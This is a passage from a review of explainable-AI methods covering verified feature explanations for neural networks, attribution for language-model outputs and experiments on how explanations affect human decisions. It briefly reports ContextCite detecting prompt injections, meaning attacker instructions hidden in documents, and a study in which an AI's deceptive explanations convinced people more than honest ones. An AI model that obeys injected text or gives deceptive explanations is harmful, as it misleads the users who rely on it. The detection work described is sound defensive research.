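*Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier. Every known method for solving NP-hard problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. So unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient method can give a score of zero to exactly the irrelevant features in all such models.

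### How a solver checks a neural network

For some models, each check in the algorithm takes little computation. If raising any feature never lowers the score, as in the credit function, each check needs only two runs of the model, one with the free features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. With 20 features, the algorithm needs at most 40 runs. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, also lists decision trees among the easy cases. Random forests are hard in theory but manageable in practice, and neural networks were hard in both, at least up to 2022.

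For a network, the solver starts by computing bounds. If savings are fixed at 1 in the credit network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and income can vary from 0 to 5, the input to the ReLU lies between −5 and 0. The ReLU therefore outputs 0, and the score is exactly 1 for every income in that range. If savings can also vary from 0 to 5, the score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a search for a counterexample finds (0, 0), where the score is 0.

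In larger networks, the bounds are often too wide to show whether the features fix the decision, because they allow combinations of unit values that no single input produces. The solver then picks a ReLU and considers two cases, one where its input is negative and one where it isn't. The bounds are tighter in each case, but every further split can double the number of cases. Sixty undecided units can lead to 2^60 cases, more than a billion billion. More efficient solvers avoid most of these cases on many problems, but verifying a ReLU network is also NP-hard.

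*VeriX* (2022) applied the feature-by-feature algorithm to neural networks. In its usual form, each feature may vary by at most a chosen distance ε from its actual value. The total running time is d · P(f), where d is the number of features and P(f) is the time one check takes on the network f. If the solver can't complete a check, the algorithm keeps that feature fixed, so the resulting set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

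### How large a network can be

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier methods could compute minimal sufficient sets only for tiny networks, with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On larger networks, those methods found sufficient sets without proving them minimal.

Running time depends on the size of the input as well as the size of the network. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) measured how VeriX's running time grew as images went from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, which raises the number of checks from 100 to 2,500. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units, a size chosen to limit how many checks timed out. The paper's own method needs only one check per explanation, but it produces a different kind of explanation and slows down more as networks get deeper.

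De Palma and colleagues worked with image networks of about 230,000 ReLUs. With a limit of 60 seconds per check, the standard approach ran for several hours per image without finding a counterexample. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 checks would take 13 hours if every check timed out. The networks De Palma and colleagues used came from research on training networks that are easier to verify, so an ordinary network of that size would probably be harder to verify. ResNet-50, the standard photograph classifier in several of the tests described earlier, has nearly ten million ReLUs.

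They illustrate the problem with a small network that classifies breast tumors from nine features, each of which may move by up to 0.6. The solver proved that features 1 to 5 could all move without changing the class, and found a counterexample for feature 6. It timed out on feature 7, proved that feature 8 could move as well, and timed out again on feature 9. The standard explanation is therefore {6, 7, 9}, although 7 and 9 may be unnecessary.

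De Palma and colleagues propose leaving undecided features free during later checks and listing them separately as "unknown". In the example, feature 7 is listed as unknown, and the solver finds counterexamples for 8 and 9 because feature 7 can now vary too. The explanation grows to four features, but the user can see that 6, 8 and 9 have counterexamples.

For one handwritten digit, the standard set covered so much of the image that it was hard to interpret. With the new method, the pixels with counterexamples covered a small area and suggested how the digit could turn into another one. However, the guarantee holds only if the unknown pixels also stay fixed.

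Their algorithm, FaVeX, also saves time by testing many features at once and reusing work from earlier checks. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), other researchers build on earlier uses of solvers, including work by Bassan and Katz, by searching for explanations on a reduced version of the network, which they refine when necessary. A set of features that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. The standard algorithm goes through the features one by one, and their order affects both the running time and the size of the set. *FAME* (2026) avoids going through them in order, and uses graphics processors and fast solvers that sometimes return no answer.

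### Choosing the range and using the result

The proof covers only the range that the user chose, and a different range can change the explanation. If the applicant's income and savings can each move by up to 1.5 from (3, 1), their sum never falls below 1. The decision then stays the same even when no feature is held fixed, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. If income can be negative, for example because of business losses, savings of 1 are no longer enough, since an income of −0.5 would lower the score to 0.5.

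Like marginal draws, a range with a separate limit for each feature includes impossible applicants. If the only counterexamples are impossible applicants, the algorithm may keep a feature fixed even though it makes no difference for any real applicant. Excluding impossible inputs requires a precise description of which inputs are possible, which is hard to write for applicants and much harder for photographs.

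When a set of features is too large to read, the user can accept a weaker guarantee to get a smaller set. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) describes probabilistic guarantees of this kind. Random runs can test them without a solver, just as they can test whether a single feature matters.

If the solver is correct and the description of the network is exact, the claim "savings of 1 guarantee the full score in this range" cannot be wrong. It is verifiable in the strictest sense, and it reduces algorithmic uncertainty for every input it covers. But the claim is only about the score, and the applicant may still fail to repay. Similarly, if a network has learned to recognize horses by a copyright tag, a solver could in principle prove that the tag's pixels are enough for the answer "horse", even when the picture shows a car.

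## Attributing the outputs of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. Each step is a classification, so the methods in the earlier sections can explain it. But an answer of 200 tokens involves 200 classifications, and readers usually want to know why the model made a particular statement, not why it chose each token. A common choice is therefore to attribute the probability of the whole statement, given the prompt and everything the model had already written. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the statement's tokens. For example, if a statement has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.36.

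Developers often use sentences or longer passages as the features, because a prompt can contain thousands of tokens and a score for each would be hard to read. Unlike pixels, text can be removed without choosing a replacement, but the remaining text may then mean something else. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

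### Removing sentences from the prompt

ContextCite is a removal method for models that answer questions from documents in the prompt. It resembles LIME, but gives every altered copy the same weight:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Make 32 copies of the documents, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each copy, compute the probability p of the statement that the model originally wrote. The model doesn't write a new answer.
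4. Convert p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The weights are the attributions.

In one case, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few of them. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

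One prompt asked which artist had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, correctly named Steven Wilson and the album *Grace for Drowning*. These sentences had the highest scores:

| Content of the sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| *Grace for Drowning* is Wilson's second solo album | 1.82 |
| The album came out on 26 September 2011 | 1.79 |
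| Opening of Wilson's biography | 1.71 |
| Wilson has worked with King Crimson and other bands | 1.46 |

The score of 1.46 means that, according to the linear model, leaving out the last sentence divides the odds of the statement by e^1.46, or about 4.3. Leaving out the release date as well divides them by e^3.25, or about 26. Running the language model twice more can test these predictions. The predictions are for the statement's exact wording, so its probability can also fall because the language model would now express the same fact differently.

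The larger Llama-3-70B gave the same answer, but its fourth-highest score, 2.93, went to a sentence about the album's Grammy nomination, which doesn't help answer the question. ContextCite scores text by its influence on the model, whether or not the text supports the statement. A sentence that does support the statement may also get a score near zero if the model already learned the fact in training.

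In tests on three collections of questions and news articles, removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the statement's probability at least as much as removing the sentences chosen by attention weights, gradients or similarity to the statement. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but badly for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. ContextCite requires 32 extra runs of the model, but the same runs can be used to explain every statement in the answer.

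The linear model may fail when several sentences contain the same fact. Removing one of them then changes little, as with the applicant whose income and savings were each enough for the full score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few altered copies out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict the results for those copies.

The researchers also used ContextCite to find prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document to change the model's answer. The injected text had the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 90% and 85% of attacks in two much smaller sets on Phi-3-mini. One of the misses may have been a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini had refused to summarize an article about a town, and the highest score went to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model still refused after the researchers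 removed the injected text.

### Statements that build on earlier ones

Suppose the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When the model computes the probability of the second sentence, the first is already part of its input, so removing the birth date from the documents may barely change that probability. ContextCite may then find no source for the second sentence. This problem matters most for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

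Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the earlier output. Their method, CAGE, starts from scores for how much each sentence in the prompt or the answer so far influenced each new sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1 for each new sentence. If A_ij is the scaled influence of sentence j on sentence i, the total influence over all paths is

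Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix.

In the example, suppose "He was born in 1990" gets all its influence from the birth date in the prompt, and "He is 34 years old" gets 0.8 of its influence from that earlier statement and 0.2 from a sentence in the prompt that gives the current year. The birth date then gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 of the credit for the age, and the current year gets 0.2. If we ignored the path through the earlier statement, the birth date would get no credit.

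On tasks that require several steps of reasoning, CAGE improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average. A drawback of the scaling is that the scores for the prompt always add up to 1, even if the model took the fact from its training and hardly used the prompt. Setting negative scores to zero also hides sentences that made the statement less likely. Walker and Ewetz do this because negative values could cancel out or grow unstable along the paths. They don't present the graph as a direct description of the model's internal computation.

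### Passing relevance through attention

Removal methods run the model many times, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass for each output token. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different tokens by computing o = Σ a_i·v_i, where v_i is a list of numbers from token i and a_i is the attention weight on that token. The ordinary LRP rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, but it doesn't specify how to divide each term's relevance between a_i and v_i, which both depend on the input.

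Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance of each product equally between a_i and v_i. A softmax turns raw scores x_i into the attention weights, and they derived a separate rule to pass relevance back through it:

R_i = x_i · (R′_i − a_i · Σ R′_j),

where R′_i is the relevance that arrives at a_i. Their method did better than existing ones in faithfulness tests on several language models, including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral.

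Dividing relevance equally between the factors of a product can make the attribution depend on the order of the multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows this for f = x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, then x3 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), then x1 gets 12 instead. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases. The softmax between the two multiplications in standard attention prevents this regrouping, but the paper also reports the effect in small trained networks without a softmax.

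An older version of LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through v_i. In BERT, a 2018 language model, its scores agreed with the effects of removing single words better than AttnLRP's did. AttnLRP does better in insertion and deletion tests, so which version is more faithful again depends on the criterion.

### Comparing an explanation with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether the words with the highest attributions were any better than random ones:

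1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and remove the others.
2. Measure how much of the prediction survives, as (score with the kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text).
3. Do the same for 50 random selections of equal size.
4. Calculate the win rate, which is the share of random selections that the explanation beats.

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 78% probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the probability is 72%, and with no text it is 50%. The two words therefore preserve (72 − 50)/(78 − 50), or 79%, of the increase over the no-text probability. Deleting most of a sentence produces odd text, which can distort the result, but keeping randomly selected words does the same, so comparing against them corrects for much of the distortion.

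Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, keeping the tokens an attribution method selected and either deleting the others or replacing them with text from other examples. The two tests differed most for Llama-3.2 on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With deletion, the win rate against random words was 86.4% for attention weights and 83.7% for the gradient. With replacement, attention fell to 42.6%, while the gradient stayed at 83.4%. A developer who used only deletion would have preferred attention, even though it did worse than random words with replacement.

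This gap of 44 percentage points was unusually large. For attention weights on short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates than deletion, so neither method is always the stricter test.

Of the 56 combinations of model, English task and attribution method that the researchers tested with deletion, 18 had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of these used the gradient. These rates don't show that all 18 were worse than random, because half were between 45% and 50%, only two were below 40%, and ties count as losses. In a five-token text, for example, the test keeps one token, and a random selection will be the same token a fifth of the time. Still, many of the gradient's rankings were no more useful than random ones.

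For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty also compared the attributions with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons. Agreement between the two was unrelated to the win rate, with absolute correlations below 0.04. On this one task, how well an explanation matched the annotators' reasons did not indicate how faithful it was to the model.

Some tests avoid a sharp cutoff by keeping each word with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that such tests can favor methods with high average scores. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The test keeps 80% of the words on average for the first method and 30% for the second, so the first may reproduce the output better only because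 more text is left. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power that makes the averages equal. In this example, a power of about 5.9 brings the first method's average down to 30%.

They then tested their own method, Grad-ELLM, which adapts the idea behind Grad-CAM to text. The score of token i in one attention layer is

H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c · λ_i · v_ic),

where λ_i measures how strongly the model attends to the token, v_ic is the c-th number in the token's list, and w_c is the slope of the output with respect to the c-th number in the attention layer's output. Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them.

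### Attributing to internal features

Scores for words don't explain what the model did with them. Some researchers therefore attribute outputs to patterns of activity inside the network, which they also call features. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they commonly use a sparse autoencoder to find more specific patterns. This is a separate network that learns to approximate a layer's activity z as

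z ≈ b + Σ a_i·d_i,

where b is a constant, d_i is the pattern for internal feature i, and a_i is how active that pattern is. Training favors accurate approximations in which most of the a_i are zero. Researchers usually name an internal feature after reading the texts that activate it most. They can also set a_i to zero, recompute z and run the rest of the model to see what changes.

An internal feature's name describes when it is active, which may differ from what it does. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders with different random starting points find different features, and that randomized ones can match trained ones on some standard tests. They work at Guide Labs, which develops an alternative, so they stand to benefit from these criticisms.

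An attribution graph connects internal features from different layers. In the version Anthropic's researchers presented in 2025, the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. Each edge is an estimate of how strongly one node directly affects another, with the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt. For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". The graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so the researchers checked this path by intervening on the model itself. When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

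Attribution methods like SHAP can also score a model's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, the October 2026 comparison mentioned earlier, used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. The researchers trained separate classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed SHAP scores for the probes. They then changed one feature at a time in GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

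Across 116 internal features, the size of the average SHAP score correlated at only 0.26–0.28 with the size of the measured effect, and the score's sign didn't predict the effect's direction. For one of the probes, three attribution methods agreed with each other more closely (correlations of 0.42–0.80), so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

Averaging probably explains part of the failure to predict direction. For a linear probe, the SHAP score of an internal feature is its weight times the difference between its activity and its baseline average. The baseline sentences and the explained sentences came from the same collection, so these differences average to nearly zero. If a feature with a weight of 2 has an average activity of 0.50 in the baseline and 0.48 in the explained sentences, its average score is −0.04, which is negative only because of sampling error. The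 linear probe's weights did predict the direction, with a correlation of 0.41. A probe can also rely on information that GPT-2 ignores, and in that case even perfect scores for the probe would not predict GPT-2's behavior.

In another test, the researchers edited sentences and checked whether the scores could identify the internal features whose activity had changed. The AUROC for SHAP was 0.79 when they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, but 0.52, about the same as guessing, when they deleted the only positive or negative word in a sentence.

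### Asking the model for its own weights

We can also ask a language model how much each factor influenced its decision, but checking the answer requires knowing the weight the model actually gave each factor. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore trained models to make decisions using known weights. They invented 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision. "Macbeth", for example, had to choose between apartments that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, but never showed the models the weights.

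To find out which weights the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues gave them new choices and estimated the weights from their answers. These estimates had a correlation with the intended weights of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers asked the models to state their weights in separate conversations, so that the models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices.

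| Correlation of stated weights with those behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the weights that the original models stated with the weights that the trained models used. The low correlations show that the trained models weren't relying on common sense, such as a general preference for larger apartments. Training on correct reports also raised the correlation for 100 new characters for whom the researchers had not taught the models any weights. It rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

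A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the weights the model used, and 0.74 means about 55%. A reader of a single report from the model can't tell which of its weights are wrong. Plunkett and colleagues measured the errors by collecting many choices and estimating the weights from them. An auditor who can do the same doesn't need the model's report, except as a suggestion of what to test. The report would be most valuable where such tests are impossible, but nobody can check it directly in those cases.

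Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models have access to their own decision process. The models may instead have learned to describe their choices while learning to make them. If so, later training could change a model's decisions without updating its description of them.

### Training a model so that its attributions hold

Madsen and colleagues argue that attribution methods often fail because models aren't trained to support them. For example, a standard model never learns what to output when a word is missing, so its response to a deletion may be meaningless. Their team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the randomization tests of saliency maps described earlier. In 2026, they presented Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model they trained to support particular attributions.

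Steerling-8B learned to generate text by filling in masked tokens. Masking a word to measure its effect therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input.

The model also has a layer of concepts with names that people can understand. To train this layer, the researchers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The raw score of each possible next token y is then a sum:

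raw score of y = Σ (contribution of concept c to y) + remainder.

Suppose the concept "sports" contributes 3 to the raw score of the word "goal", other concepts contribute −0.5, and the remainder is 0.7. The raw score is 3.2, and switching off "sports" at this layer lowers it by exactly 3, because the model computes the score as this sum.

Madsen and colleagues found that Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2–16 times as much computation. In smaller models trained with different amounts of computation, adding the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Models trained with more computation also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. These are the developer's own measurements, but they are evidence against the common assumption that a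 model has to become much weaker to be easier to explain.

The exact sum covers only the step from concepts to output. An ordinary transformer still computes how active each concept is, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain every part of it. A concept's name may also leave out some of what the concept represents. If the "sports" concept carries information about gender, its contribution is still exact, but a reader who relies on the name will miss part of what influenced the output.

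Training a model with masks also leaves open how to divide credit between words. Steerling-8B's input attributions measure the effect of masking one token at a time, so, like occlusion, they can miss the importance of an answer that appears twice in the prompt, because one copy remains when the other is masked.

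## Giving explanations to the people who decide

A doctor or loan officer who gets a model's advice with an attribution still has to decide whether to follow the advice. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help with this. Some measure how uncertain participants feel or how much they trust the system. Others measure how well participants predict what the model will do, or how often their final decisions are right. An explanation can improve one of these results while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

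### Feeling less uncertain

In Liu's *In AI We Trust?* (2021), 491 participants received no explanation, an empty one or a real one for an AI system's decisions. An empty (or "placebic") explanation has the form of an explanation but adds no information, for instance "We rejected this application because it did not meet our criteria."

According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), empty explanations in Liu's study reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people thought the explanations came from a human, but not when they thought a machine had produced them. Liu also varied whether the system's rules came from human programmers or machine learning, so "human" probably refers to programmed rules. If so, the empty explanations did not reassure people about learned rules like those of a neural network.

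Liu measured uncertainty with six questions about, for example, how confident people were in predicting the system's judgments and how well they felt they knew the system. The answers measure only people's own sense of certainty. Aquilino, Bisconti and Marchetti reprint the questions in *Trust in AI* for their own planned experiments.

Other experiments have had mixed results on how easily an empty explanation produces this feeling. Shymanski and colleagues cite two of them. In a study by Eiband and colleagues, empty explanations for food recommendations raised trust as much as real ones. In a study of heatmaps by Nourani and colleagues, meaningful and meaningless highlights led to different levels of confidence. One possible reason for the difference is that people can see at a glance when a heatmap misses the object, while an empty sentence can sound fine.

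Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 people to choose when fictional workers should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the largest total payout. The participants practiced on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. A third also read an explanation with useful information about the rules, a third read one with no useful information, and a third read none. Everyone then answered ten new scenarios without help, with a bonus for accuracy.

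Participants rated the useful and the empty explanations as equally satisfying. But those who read the useful ones earned significantly larger bonuses than the other two groups, and those who read the empty ones did no better than those who read none. The researchers wrote the useful explanations themselves to teach the task, so the experiment provides little evidence about attributions. But it shows that a satisfaction survey can fail to distinguish explanations that teach people something from those that don't.

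Trust can also rise without a matching rise in understanding. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people rated a system for optimization tasks with and without explanations. They trusted it more overall with an explanation, whether that was a picture, a set of rules or ordinary language. But they didn't consistently rate it as more understandable or predictable. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

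An explanation can also make a false answer more persuasive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants judged headlines or trivia statements that an AI system had labeled true or false, with or without an explanation. The deceptive explanations convinced participants more than the honest ones did.

Some researchers measure trust by observing whether people follow an AI's advice, rather than by questionnaire. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that give a range of feature values that would change the AI's output. When participants could see all the features, those who received these explanations followed the AI more often than those who received none. When key features were hidden, every group followed it in most scenarios, and the explanations made no difference. Behavior is better evidence of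 trust than a rating, but following the AI more often improves decisions only if its advice is good.

### Predicting the model's output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was linear, so its weights explained it exactly. If people didn't benefit from seeing the weights, the reason can't be that the explanation was unfaithful.

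The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used apartments from one New York neighborhood. Some participants got a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others got one with eight. Half of the participants with each model saw its weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for the typical apartments, so only the presentation differed. A fifth group had no model. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

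People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. For them, the explanation reduced both algorithmic uncertainty and how uncertain they felt. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, even though their explanation was equally exact.

Being better able to predict the model's output did not lead people to make better use of it. On typical apartments, those who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. They reported more confidence in its predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Following it more closely would have helped, because people's adjustments on average made their estimates less accurate than the model's.

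The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its prediction was much too high. The weights showed the cause of the error, yet people who saw them gave estimates closer to the bad prediction than people who saw only the output did. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had nearly the same results, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

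In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned that they would get a model's help. The researchers then calculated the "weight of advice",

|u2 − u1| / |m − u1|,

where u1 is the first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u2 is the final estimate. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature model received about the same weight. But people who saw the weights corrected the model's errors better than in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people had noticed the odd layouts before the details of the model could distract them.

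They tested this idea in the fourth experiment by giving some participants a note that pointed out unusual apartments. Without the note, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the error, but the note essentially removed this disadvantage. This is good evidence that the weights had overloaded people with information and kept them from noticing a problem.

People are also poor judges of whether they understand a model. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen explanations of single outputs overrated their understanding, especially if they weren't experts. Participants rated their understanding lower after taking a test.

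Many developers now use language models to turn attributions into prose, which may make them easier to read. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested such texts for a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the texts from SHAP values and also stood in for human readers. In one task, they had to say whether the forecast's error was under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30% or larger:

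| Information | Correct | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and features | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| SHAP values and accuracy statistics added | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| Explanatory text added as well | 39.2% | 3.92 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the rows, but confidence was clearly higher in the other two rows than in the first. Adding the text to the SHAP values and statistics did not raise confidence significantly further. In a separate experiment with empty texts, Lukassen and colleagues found that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. In another experiment, the texts made the language models less likely to flag forecasts for unusual inputs as unreliable.

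The task in the table may have been too hard for any explanation to help. The error was 5–15% for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so always answering "5–15%" would have been right 48% of the time, a higher rate than in any row of the table. Language models may also react differently to explanations than people do, so these results are mainly a reason to run the same tests with human readers.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

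Following a model's wrong advice is called overreliance, and it can go unnoticed if only final accuracy is measured. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the model 90%. If an attribution leads the person to accept every answer, their accuracy rises to 90%, even though they have stopped judging the advice. If the model were right only 50% of the time, accepting every answer would lower their accuracy to 50%.

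Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, therefore look for "complementary performance", in which the person and the model together do better than either alone. They argue that an explanation can produce this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. By "verify" they mean establishing that the answer is correct, not testing a claim about the model.

Two of their examples explain a model's answer by highlighting text. In the first, a model says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the words in a trusted encyclopedia article that give his birthplace. A reader can confirm the answer in seconds. In the second, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme, but the review then criticizes the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what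 the model relied on, but a reader who looks only at them will accept the wrong answer. To catch the mistake, the reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

Faithfulness is therefore not enough to make an explanation helpful for a single decision, and Fok and Weld argue that it isn't necessary either. If the model produced "Ulm" from patterns in its training data and found the encyclopedia sentence afterwards, the sentence would misrepresent how the model reached its answer, but a reader could still use it to confirm the answer. They limit this argument to isolated decisions and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging or for learning over time what a model can do.

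Even a very inaccurate model can help a person who can reliably check its answers. Suppose a person classifies 80% of images correctly and a model only 10%, but the person can always tell when the model is right. The person accepts the model's correct answers and classifies the other images alone. If their errors are independent, the expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

A heatmap can sometimes expose a bad answer even when it can't confirm a good one, for example by highlighting something outside the lung in a scan for lung cancer. But Fok and Weld argue that this rarely improves decisions. A model can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, as with the film review, or right for a bad reason, in which case a person who rejects its answer makes a mistake. Even when the warning is justified, the person still has to find the right answer without help.

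To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 20 of these, the explanation was a list of important features, highlighted text or an attribution map. None of the 20 showed that such explanations produced complementary performance. In one, on classifying the sentiment of texts, the person and model together beat either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld credit the explanation in five cases, where it was a written argument or a highlighted path through a maze, and they judged that it let people check the answer.

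This is strong evidence that attributions rarely help people outperform the model, but weaker evidence for the theory. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, so the theory still needs tests on new tasks. A count also gives small and large studies equal weight. In one entry, the income prediction experiment from *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), only nine participants saw the chart of Shapley values. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, since an explanation can improve people's decisions without making them better than those of an excellent model.

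Explanations can also make decisions worse. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study by Jesus and colleagues in which people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving the human-AI team's results.

### Doctors with correct and biased advice

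A doctor's expertise might expose a bad explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without them. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were based on the patients' images.

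The clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations, and 11.3 points below it when they saw biased predictions. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not restore the lost accuracy. If these effects stayed the same in practice, the harm would outweigh the benefit once more than about 28% of predictions were biased, since 4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3) ≈ 0.28.

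In the biased cases, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An attribution can therefore reveal the right warning sign and still fail to change the decision. The clinicians were reading short case descriptions in a survey, not treating patients, so they may have had less reason to look closely than they would at work, though doctors in a busy hospital may also have less time to do so.

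The 4.4-point gain comes from the prediction and the explanation together. An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons measured their effects separately. The surgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with a model's predictions, and then with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, gives their accuracy as 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The second, of 0.8 percentage points, amounts to one more correct scan for every five surgeons. Because the maps always came last, practice may account for part of this gain.

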